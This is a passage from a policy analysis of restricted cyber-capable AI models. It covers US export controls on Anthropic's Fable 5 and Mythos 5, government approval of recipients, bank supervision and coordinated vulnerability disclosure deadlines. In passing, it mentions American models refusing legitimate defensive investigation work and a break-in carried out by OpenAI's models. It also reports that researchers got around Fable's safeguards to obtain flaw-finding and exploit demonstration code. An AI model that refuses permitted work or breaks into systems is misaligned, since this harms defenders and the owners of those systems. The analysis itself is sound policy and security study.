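Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). The administration did not publish it. The framework covers only closed models, according to people briefed on the White House meetings (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). It would therefore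 not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Executive Order 14409 forbids using its section on frontier models to impose a compulsory licence. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed one under a different law.

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government sent it a letter barring foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day.

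The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the finding, but if these results are right, the order only blocked access to an ability that people could get from other models.

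#### The legal basis

The best public account of the order's legal basis is the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party. They understood the order to be an "is informed" letter under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. Such a letter notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular product and can take effect immediately, whereas the Commerce Department normally publishes lists of controlled products and destinations.

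Section 744.22 deals with products that might serve foreign military intelligence. The four members asked what evidence there was of that risk, and whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Their account is informed but not official, because they were asking the department to confirm the legal basis.

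It was also unclear what counted as an export. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing June 16 2026* (2026) noted that the answer depended on whether the controls covered only the model's weights or also the dangerous content it could produce. A foreign customer with hosted access never receives the weights, so if the controls covered only the weights, the department would have had little basis for cutting that customer off.

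#### Why Anthropic could not just block foreigners

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Suppose a New York bank uses Fable through a single account. Its coding tools, its fraud software and an AI agent that runs overnight all send requests with the bank's keys. An engineer in Mumbai, a contractor in Kraków and a Canadian in the New York office may be using those tools, but Anthropic can see only that the requests come from the bank.

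Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved this, because US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). That includes the Canadian in New York. The rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so checking passports isn't always enough either. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for indirect routes, such as a sales platform that automatically switches to the newest model.

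The bank could ask its staff for proof of status and give them separate accounts, but this would take a large firm weeks. Anthropic's vetting wouldn't have helped much, since its photo check covers the person who applies and not every colleague who later uses the model. The problem is manageable for Mythos because each of its few hundred approved recipients could supply a list of users. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, which makes checking every user close to impossible.

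#### The appeal and the return of the models

On 15 June, more than 50 security leaders asked the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing that they hampered efforts to prevent attacks, according to Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026). The signatories came from universities and from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and NVIDIA. As a Glasswing partner, NVIDIA had itself lost a tool, but the argument didn't depend on who made it. Defenders had lost the strongest model, while attackers could still use the other models that had reproduced Amazon's results.

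The two models came back on different schedules.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce approves its return to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted, but other Glasswing members still waiting |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms | Anthropic announces that access is restored, without mentioning foreign members |

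The group approved on 26 June included more than 100 US institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore foreign members' access, although the controls had formally ended. If the Korean forum summary described earlier is right that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations until October, some foreign members may have gone nearly four months without a current Mythos model.

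Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms for lifting the controls in a letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

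Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and computing power to test them. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the settlement inconveniences customers around the world.

The dispute also affected OpenAI. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June, at the administration's request, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

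The trouble arose partly because nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale and is drafting it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score near the bottom on the first measure, since a much weaker model could do the same. A shared scale would make decisions easier to predict, but the companies drafting it would all benefit from a high threshold for intervention, so the government should set that threshold itself.

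### Governments as recipients

The NSA had Mythos Preview in April, but CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, did not. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*, citing Axios, reported that CISA was not part of Glasswing. Leaving CISA out made little sense for a programme meant to protect critical infrastructure, because CISA works with the small utilities and hospitals that no provider was going to admit individually.

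CISA's access was reportedly "imminent" by 12 June, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing June 12 2026* (2026). Anthropic switched off its newest models the same day. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing June 11 2026* (2026) reports that senior technology officials at other civilian agencies were frustrated that the White House had given them no guidance on adopting Mythos.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, it declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Yet the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos while the department's leadership tried to drive Anthropic out. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).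 A presidential memorandum of 5 June then directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Allied governments depend on both Anthropic and Washington for access. Britain got early access through AISI, which tested Mythos Preview, but testing a model is different from using it to defend a health service. The June expansion admitted foreign organisations, but ten days later the export order treated British defenders like any other foreigners. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed AI of its own.

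The August framework did little to reassure allies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that those outside the process would have to guess how it worked. An ally planning its defences around Mythos needs to know whether it qualifies as a trusted partner and how much warning it would get before losing access. Without that information, the ally would be wise to keep a second model ready, even a weaker one.

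### What bank supervisors can demand

Members of the House wrote in their *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter* that the announcement of Mythos-level systems prompted financial regulators and allied governments to begin examining new threats to banks and their software suppliers. These examinations do not by themselves change what a bank may do with such a model, but supervisors in the US, the UK and the euro area already have general rules, all older than Mythos, that are relevant to access.

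Since 2022, American banks have had to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer incident. British banks must show that they can keep important services running through severe disruption, and their regulators can oversee technology suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical. In the euro area, the DORA regulation requires banks to report major incidents and keep a register of technology suppliers. Some banks must also have testers attack their live systems, normally at least once every three years. A restricted cyber model could help with those tests.

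These reporting duties generally begin only when an incident occurs. A bank that uses Mythos to find fifty serious flaws in its payment system would not usually have to report them unless someone had exploited one, though a supervisor can still ask about them during an inspection. A supervisor that collected such lists from every bank could spot a weakness they all shared, but it would also hold a collection that attackers would want to steal. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws that Order 14409 created.

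A bank's loss of access to a model is a more immediate concern for supervisors. DORA requires banks to have exit plans for outside technology that supports critical functions, and British supervisors expect something similar. The June order was a good test of such plans, because any bank relying on Fable or Mythos lost access to both in one evening. A supervisor could reasonably ask a bank which model it would use instead, and whether it stores its findings where it could still reach them after losing access.

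Access remains uneven. Order 14409 directed CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order provided no new money, so these banks may be allowed to use a model long before they have anyone to run it.

### Should the state approve recipients?

The best argument for state approval is that governments know things a provider can't find out. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a hostile state has secretly bought a small testing firm, and Anthropic's published checks would probably miss the purchase. But the agency usually can't reveal its source, so an innocent firm could lose access without learning what to dispute.

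Officials can be held accountable only if people can see what they decide. This weakens the argument for preferring elected officials, who answer to voters and Congress, over Anthropic, which answers to its shareholders and competes with some of its applicants. In September, 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the administration to publish the standards and structure of its AI framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' position.

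Five Democratic senators argued in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that customers who can't predict when Washington will cut off an American model will turn to Chinese ones. They pointed to a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models in July, because American models kept refusing the work. That example concerns safeguards rather than export controls, but it does show that defenders who can't use an American model have an alternative. Their other example was a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the June order, which is evidence of investors' expectations rather than customers' behaviour.

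Political favour is harder to measure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in the spring that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic", and weeks later another department was deciding which customers the company could serve. That looks bad, but it doesn't show that the June order was a punishment. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to limit GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI received a request and could plan its launch around it, whereas Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening.

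The government's power also makes it harder for companies to decline requests under its voluntary framework. A company that has seen Commerce shut down a rival's product is unlikely to refuse when officials ask for early access or suggest removing a name from its list. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating by contract gives "a huge amount of power" to whichever agency negotiates the contract. She was talking about the Pentagon, but the same applies to the commitments Anthropic made to Commerce.

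A narrow veto would keep most of the benefit. The provider would choose recipients under published criteria and send their names to the government, which would have perhaps ten working days to object. The government would have to give written reasons for any objection and show any secret evidence to an independent judge. If it did not object in time, the recipients would be approved. Officials could still object for political reasons, but they would have to leave a record. The ten-day wait would matter little, even when a model's lead is only five months.

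This would need a law, because a president can rewrite an executive order at any time. The five senators want a statute, and Anthropic said on the day of the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Both were responding to a process they disliked, so they may agree less once someone drafts the details.

### The rules in December 2026

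The newest measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all three. Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models do not hack systems in unintended ways, which matters for recipients whose tests could reach someone else's network.

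As Mascellino describes it, the accord has no rules for choosing recipients. Amazon and Microsoft, which distribute restricted models through their clouds, are not among the six companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Mascellino says the companies agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards, so they could still set rules on recipients.

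| US measure | Force | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under Order 14409 | Voluntary | The government sees covered closed models first and helps choose early recipients |
| Export law | Binding | The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are gone, but Commerce can reimpose them |
| Computer crime law | Binding | Breaking into a system without permission is a crime, with or without AI |
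| September accord | Voluntary | Providers accept controls and audits |

Under these rules, a Dutch bank that wants Red Team Access has to satisfy Anthropic but does not need the kind of American licence that Commerce required in June. If the bank applies for Specialized Access, the US government takes part in the review. At either level, Commerce could end the bank's access with another letter to Anthropic, and Order 14409 gives the bank no rights enforceable in an American court.

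## Disclosing flaws that affect many firms

A recipient that starts scanning with the model will eventually find a flaw in code that other companies also use. It must then tell the people who can fix the flaw without telling anyone who would exploit it. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately and publishing it later under agreed rules. The period between report and publication is often an embargo, in which everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret while somebody prepares a fix.

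### One flaw from discovery to publication

Alder and Birch, the invented cloud companies from the contract example, both rely on the open-source library in which Alder found a flaw. More people learn about the flaw at each step of disclosure.

| Step | Who knows | Who could exploit the knowledge | Who can delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Alder's testers, and the provider if it keeps records | An insider, or a thief with Alder's login | Alder |
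| Triage | Also any outside firm that checks the finding | That firm's staff, or anyone who breaks into it | The firm, if it has a queue |
| Private report | Also the library's maintainers | Anyone who can read their security mail | A maintainer who doesn't reply |
| Fix | Also reviewers and testers | Anyone who spots the fix in public code | The maintainers |
| Early notice | Also selected firms that ship the library | Staff at any of those firms | The slowest firm, if the others agree to wait |
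| Release | Anyone who studies the patch | Attackers able to work backwards from it | Firms that must build their own updates |
| Public advisory | Everyone | Everyone | Users who put off installing the update |

Alder reproduces the flaw by getting the attack to work on a clean copy of the library, and finds out which versions the flaw affects. According to OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company's reports include the affected versions and, where possible, a working demonstration, and a security engineer reviews each report before it goes out.

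Triage, which often involves outsiders, means checking whether a flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes external research firms that triage Claude's findings and also notify the maintainers. Like a company that scans many hospitals, these firms are attractive targets for attackers.

Alder sends its report to the library's security address or through a private form, because posting it on a public bug tracker would reveal the flaw immediately. At some projects, one person handles all such reports. The coordinator at GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, had done the job since 2020 and announced in July that they would stop tracking new reports in November. GNOME had no successor lined up at the time (GNOME, 2026).

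The maintainers can write the fix in private or in the project's public code. Linux developers often do it in public without mentioning security, hoping nobody notices one change among thousands. In a 2026 case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim shared details of a serious Linux flaw with a closed group of engineers under embargo while the fix went into the public code. Someone else worked out what the fix was for and published the flaw, which ended the embargo. AI models can now check every public change cheaply, so this concealment is becoming less effective.

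*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) suggested that nobody should use a language model to write a patch under embargo, because the companies that run public models may train on what users type, which could also leak details of the flaw. Stanley coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack. The risk depends on the service's terms, and giving up AI help would slow the fix.

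When the maintainers release the fix, Birch still has to install it, and companies that build the library into their own products have to test and ship updates. To give such companies some warning, Willis (2025) announced that Google's Project Zero would publish the product's name and the deadline, but no details, within about a week of reporting a flaw. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, for example, lists a macOS flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Birch could use such a notice to keep engineers free, but an attacker could also use it to choose what to scan. A capable model makes the notice more useful to an attacker than it was in 2025.

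### Early notice through linux-distros

Open-source projects have a well-established system for the early-notice step, a private mailing list called linux-distros. It is for organisations that package Linux and its libraries for other people. Members include Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and the Linux teams at Amazon and Microsoft. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out its rules.

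An embargo on the list can last at most 14 days, and the organisers prefer fewer than seven. In January 2025, flaws in the programs Git and rsync each stayed on the list for about five days, according to figures from Openwall. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must post enough detail on the public oss-security list for non-members to fix it too. That person may hold back working exploit code for up to about a month longer.

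The list is mainly for packaging and testing existing repairs. Fourteen days would be far too short to repair a difficult flaw, but anyone who finds a flaw is supposed to consider telling the maintainers first. For flaws in the Linux kernel, they must wait for the maintainers' fix before telling the list. The fourteen days are therefore in addition to whatever time the maintainers needed.

To join, an organisation must have users outside itself and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. It must also contribute work, such as testing patches, and find someone trusted to vouch for it. Members discuss each application in public, so a rejected applicant can read the reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI usually tell rejected applicants less. If Birch builds a version of Linux only for its own servers, it can't join, however many customers those servers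 support.

A member that leaks information must urgently tell the list and the finder, investigate the leak, and explain how it will prevent another. Access programmes for restricted models could copy this rule almost unchanged.

### Three policies on deadlines

A finder usually sets a date on which it will publish the flaw even if the vendor would prefer to wait. Without a deadline, a vendor could leave a reported flaw unfixed for years. Google Project Zero (2019) found that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years in which the team enforced deadlines, and that another issued security updates twice as often. Those are the team's own examples, and the vendors may have had other reasons to improve.

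Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now follow quite different disclosure rules. The main sources are Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* for its own rules and *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) for Google's.

| | Deadline in December 2026 | Later deadline | If no fix is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others, if reported from 1 January 2027 | May allow 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress |
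| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | Publishes anyway |
| OpenAI | None | None announced | Usually waits for consent, but may publish if the maker is unresponsive or too slow |

Anthropic's policy covers only flaws that Anthropic discovers. A Glasswing member that uses Mythos to find a flaw sets its own disclosure date, within what Anthropic calls responsible disclosure norms, so one member could reasonably wait 30 days and another 90 before disclosing the same flaw.

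Both Anthropic and Project Zero disclose flaws faster when attackers are already using them. Anthropic then aims to publish within seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. Otherwise, it generally waits 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

Under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero used to publish details of a flaw 30 days after the fix, so a fix on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a fix on day 83 meant day 113. It now publishes on day 90 in both cases. For now, the change gives fast vendors more time before publication and slow vendors less. When the deadline falls to 30 days, almost everyone will have less time than under the old policy.

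The team also stopped negotiating with vendors. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and says it can no longer argue about whether each fix is complete. It still expects to make rare exceptions for hardware. Unlike Anthropic, it ignores severity when it sets deadlines, because a more serious flaw isn't necessarily easier for attackers to find. That is true, but a vendor with ten reports still needs to know which to fix first, and Anthropic's longer deadline for less serious flaws helps with that.

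OpenAI's flexibility suits a maintainer who is working hard on a difficult fix. It is less useful to firms such as Birch, which can't plan without a set date. The policy dates from September 2025, before any of the restricted cyber models, and OpenAI said then that it expected to change the policy substantially.

A published deadline helps only if the finder keeps to it. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched its public list of findings, the security firm VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being published. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, so it will have to decide far more often whether to keep to the deadline.

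### Shorter or longer?

The case for a shorter embargo is that secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If several groups run similar models on the same code, they are likely to find some of the same flaws. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using language models were already submitting duplicate reports of flaws still under embargo. Nine hours after Kim reported the Linux flaw described above, another researcher reported it independently. Attackers don't report the flaws they find, so the real number of rediscoveries must be higher than the number of duplicate reports.

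Suppose the chance of rediscovery is the same every day. If another group has a 5% chance of finding the flaw within 90 days, it has a 1.7% chance within 30. Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 then avoids rediscovery in about 3% of cases, which may not justify rushing the maintainers. If the 90-day chance is 60%, the 30-day chance is 26%, and the shorter embargo avoids rediscovery in about a third of cases. Nobody has published good estimates of the true rate, which probably varies a lot between flaws.

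The Linux kernel's developers have gone furthest towards public disclosure. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes a proposal by Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, that any security bug found by AI should be treated as public. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that the kernel's documentation now takes this position, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time.

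GNOME's coordinator thought immediate disclosure was too extreme and unkind to maintainers, who would feel pressure to fix everything at once. GNOME chose a 30-day embargo instead, for flaws reported from August onward. Its maintainers normally fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or never fixed it, so the last two months of a 90-day embargo achieved nothing. Once an unfixed flaw was public, other contributors sometimes fixed it.

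The case for a longer embargo is strongest where the fix is difficult or slow to reach users. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but volunteers still have to check that a repair doesn't break anything, and utilities may be slow to install it. If the deadline passes before the fix is installed, every attacker can learn of a flaw that perhaps only one or two had found. That is worse for users than a 60% chance that somebody else knows about it.

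A shorter disclosure deadline helps only if it leads to an earlier fix or lets users protect themselves in another way. For an ordinary software library with active maintainers, 30 days looks reasonable, provided the finder supplies a tested patch and grants a short extension when someone is finishing the work. Hardware and industrial equipment need longer deadlines.

A recipient can also test how urgent a flaw is by running a commercially available model, or an open-weight one such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, over the same code. If the weaker model finds the flaw within a few attempts, an attacker can too, and the embargo should be as short as possible. If only the restricted model finds it, the recipient probably has until open models can find it too.

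### Two embargoes that involved many companies

#### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as bank.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server looking up a name includes a random number in its query and accepts an answer only if it repeats that number. There were 65,536 possible numbers, so a forger could occasionally guess right, but after a wrong guess the forger usually had to wait hours before the server looked up the name again.

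In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. An attacker could ask the server for 1.bank.com, then 2.bank.com, then 3.bank.com, and each request gave a new chance to guess. One successful forgery could redirect all traffic for bank.com to the attacker.

Kaminsky told a small group of engineers about the flaw, and they met at Microsoft's headquarters in March. Microsoft, Cisco, the makers of the most widely used DNS server and many others all released patches on 8 July. The patches made each server send its queries from random ports, so a forger had to guess the port number as well as the query's ID number, out of up to about four billion combinations.

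Kaminsky planned to explain the attack at a conference on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate. On 21 July one of them published a guess that was nearly right, and a security company that knew the details accidentally confirmed it. Attack code was public within days. Users had 13 days to install the patch before the details came out, instead of the planned 29. The companies had still kept the flaw secret for months, until the patches were ready.

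The embargo worked partly because relatively few organisations make DNS software, so a small group could protect most of the internet. The fix also revealed little about the flaw. Experts had recommended random ports for years, so the patch didn't show which new attack had made them urgent. Few fixes reveal so little. The one-line OpenBSD patch described earlier, for example, shows exactly which check was missing.

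#### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in how processors save time by starting work that may turn out not to be needed. A malicious program could use traces of this work to read data belonging to other programs. On a shared cloud server, that might include another customer's passwords.

Project Zero reported processor flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Its normal deadline would have been 30 August, but it made an exception, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Linux developers had to make large changes to the kernel in public, and by the end of December outsiders were working out why. After press reports on 2 January, the companies published on 3 January, 216 days after Project Zero's first report.

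Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been preparing for months, but many smaller cloud companies learned about the flaws from the news. Several of them set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. Intel hadn't warned the US government's emergency response team either. Keeping a flaw secret also limits how many people can test the fix. Even after the long preparation, Intel told customers on 22 January to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

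Other research teams had independently found parts of the problem before January without help from AI, so the seven-month embargo was already risky in 2017. An embargo that long would be much riskier now that AI can help people find flaws.

The smaller cloud companies were left out because the people who chose the group concentrated on the largest firms. An access programme could easily repeat the mistake by telling only its members, who already have confidentiality agreements and ways to contact one another. But a firm can have access to a model without using the affected code. Alder should ask who can repair the library or ship the repair to users, and tell those organisations whether or not they belong to its provider's programme. Firms that only run the library, however large, can wait until the repair is released to everyone.

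### A flaw in a competitor's product

Suppose Alder finds a flaw in backup software that Birch sells and only Birch can repair. Alder should at first tell only Birch. US law generally doesn't oblige Alder to tell anyone, so the duty has to come from its contract with the provider or from industry practice.

Alder should set its publication date by the same rule for every company, as Project Zero did with Microsoft in 2015. It also should not be the only judge of its disputes with Birch. Anthropic takes a finding to an outside coordinator if the maker doesn't respond within 15 days, and Alder could do the same. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University has worked as a coordinator since 1988.

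If the flaw is in the shared library, Alder should notify the library's maintainers, who can then decide with Alder whom to tell early. Birch should not hear later than other firms in the same position just because it competes with Alder.

FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) was written for such cases. HackerOne's summary of the guidelines lists six principles: prepare processes and relationships in advance, communicate clearly, build trust, minimise stakeholders' exposure, respond quickly if a flaw gets out early, and use coordinators when appropriate. Under these principles, Alder and Birch would exchange security contacts before either finds a flaw, and agree in advance what both will publish if the embargo fails. The principles are too general to settle how many days Birch should get.

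#### Whether the finder may patch itself first

Companies that find a flaw want to protect themselves. When OpenAI finds one in other people's software, its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected code and, if so, involves the relevant staff.

Members who learn of a flaw from the linux-distros list face stricter rules. They may use the information only to prepare a fix for their users and, in rare, extreme cases, to make discreet changes to systems that those users' security depends on. Amazon's Linux team, for example, may not pass the warning to colleagues who run Amazon's cloud. This prevents a company from using its membership to protect its other businesses before its competitors can protect theirs.

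The finder is in a different position because it already had the information. Leaving Alder's customers exposed wouldn't make Birch's any safer. But to prevent the delay described in the contract example, Alder should send its report before it deploys its repair. It should also confine the repair to servers it controls, because an attacker could find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of any software that customers download.

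### The EU's reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report some flaws to the authorities. The Act also applies to organisations that support open-source projects, to the extent that they are involved in developing such products. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) gives the deadlines for reporting a flaw that attackers are exploiting.

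| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | General information and an initial assessment |
| 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | A final report |

The same first two deadlines apply to severe security incidents, and a final report is due a month after the second notice. Manufacturers submit all these notices and reports through one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The site was live by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

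The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty begins only when a manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. As under the banks' incident rules, Alder need not report flaws merely because it found them with Mythos. A successful attack by its own authorised testers doesn't trigger the duty either. China's rule is much broader because it covers flaws that nobody has exploited.

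If attackers exploit the shared library in a product that Birch sells, Birch must report it even though somebody else wrote the code. It doesn't have to report if its product never runs the vulnerable part. The rule also covers old products that Birch no longer supports. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The report normally goes to national response teams in every EU country where Birch sells the product, and it may describe a flaw that has no patch yet. This spreads dangerous information widely, though at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. In exceptional circumstances, the first team to receive the report can delay passing it on.

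From 11 December 2027, the Act will also partly settle whom a recipient must tell. According to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*, a manufacturer that identifies a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source one, will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if no one has exploited the flaw. Alder could then no longer lawfully repair the library in its own products without telling the library's maintainer.

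### The same flaw under two deadlines

Alder reports the library flaw on 5 January 2027. The maintainers have a fix ready on 29 January, tell the linux-distros mailing list that day and release the fix on 3 February. Full details would go online on 4 February under a 30-day rule, or on 5 April under a 90-day rule, with or without a fix.

| | Fix released 3 February | Fix released three weeks late, on 24 February |
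|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule | Users have 1 day to install it before the details appear | The details are public for 20 days before a fix exists |
| 90-day rule | Users have 61 days | Users have 40 days |

The 90-day rule looks better in both columns, but the table assumes that nobody else finds the flaw and that attackers can't learn it from the patch. If they can work it out from the patch within hours, the 61 days are worth little, and users have to install the fix immediately under either rule. The table also assumes that maintainers work equally fast under the longer deadline. If it led them to start a month later, users would be exposed for another month to anyone who had found the flaw independently.

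Anthropic's new policy would soften the 30-day rule. If the maintainers asked for the 14-day extension, the deadline would move to 18 February, and the late fix would leave users exposed for 6 days instead of 20. If the fix came out on time, Anthropic would normally withhold the full technical details until 5 March.

If Alder told the linux-distros list on 29 January and the maintainers then discovered that their repair didn't work, the list's limit would still require the embargo to end by 12 February, twelve days before the new fix was ready. Alder should therefore wait until the maintainers have tested the repair before it gives early notice.

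An attack would override both deadlines. Suppose Birch sells a product in the EU that contains the library, and at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 20 January Birch becomes reasonably certain that criminals are exploiting the flaw. It must send an early warning by 3 p.m. on Thursday and a fuller notice by 3 p.m. on Saturday. Under a seven-day rule like Anthropic's, Alder would aim to publish by 27 January. If the maintainers released an emergency fix on 27 January, Birch's final report would be due on 10 February.

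## Getting flaws fixed and measuring the result

Disclosure rules decide when people learn of a flaw, but users stay exposed until someone fixes the code and they install the fix. In May 2026, six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than by how fast they could find them.

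Companies that own their code have patched it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Open-source projects were much slower. Anthropic estimated it had reported 530 critical or high-severity flaws to them, and it knew of patches for 75. Open-source fixes usually have to wait until a volunteer has time, whereas a company can tell its engineers to drop other work.

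Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because most of the reports were still within their 90-day deadline, and because it had probably missed some repairs that projects made without announcing them. But it also admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system. Several maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

### What a report costs a maintainer

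*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl, the data-transfer library, handled the three or four security reports it received each week. One of a team of seven experienced maintainers usually replied within an hour. The team then tested the claim, questioned the reporter and decided whether the problem was a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. This took between a few hours and several days, and usually involved several people. For the few valid reports, the team also had to work out exactly what triggered the flaw, agree on its severity and write a patch.

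If each report takes the team six hours in total, three or four a week would take about 21 hours, which seven people can handle. Forty-five reports arriving at once, as happened to curl this November, would take 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks for one person.

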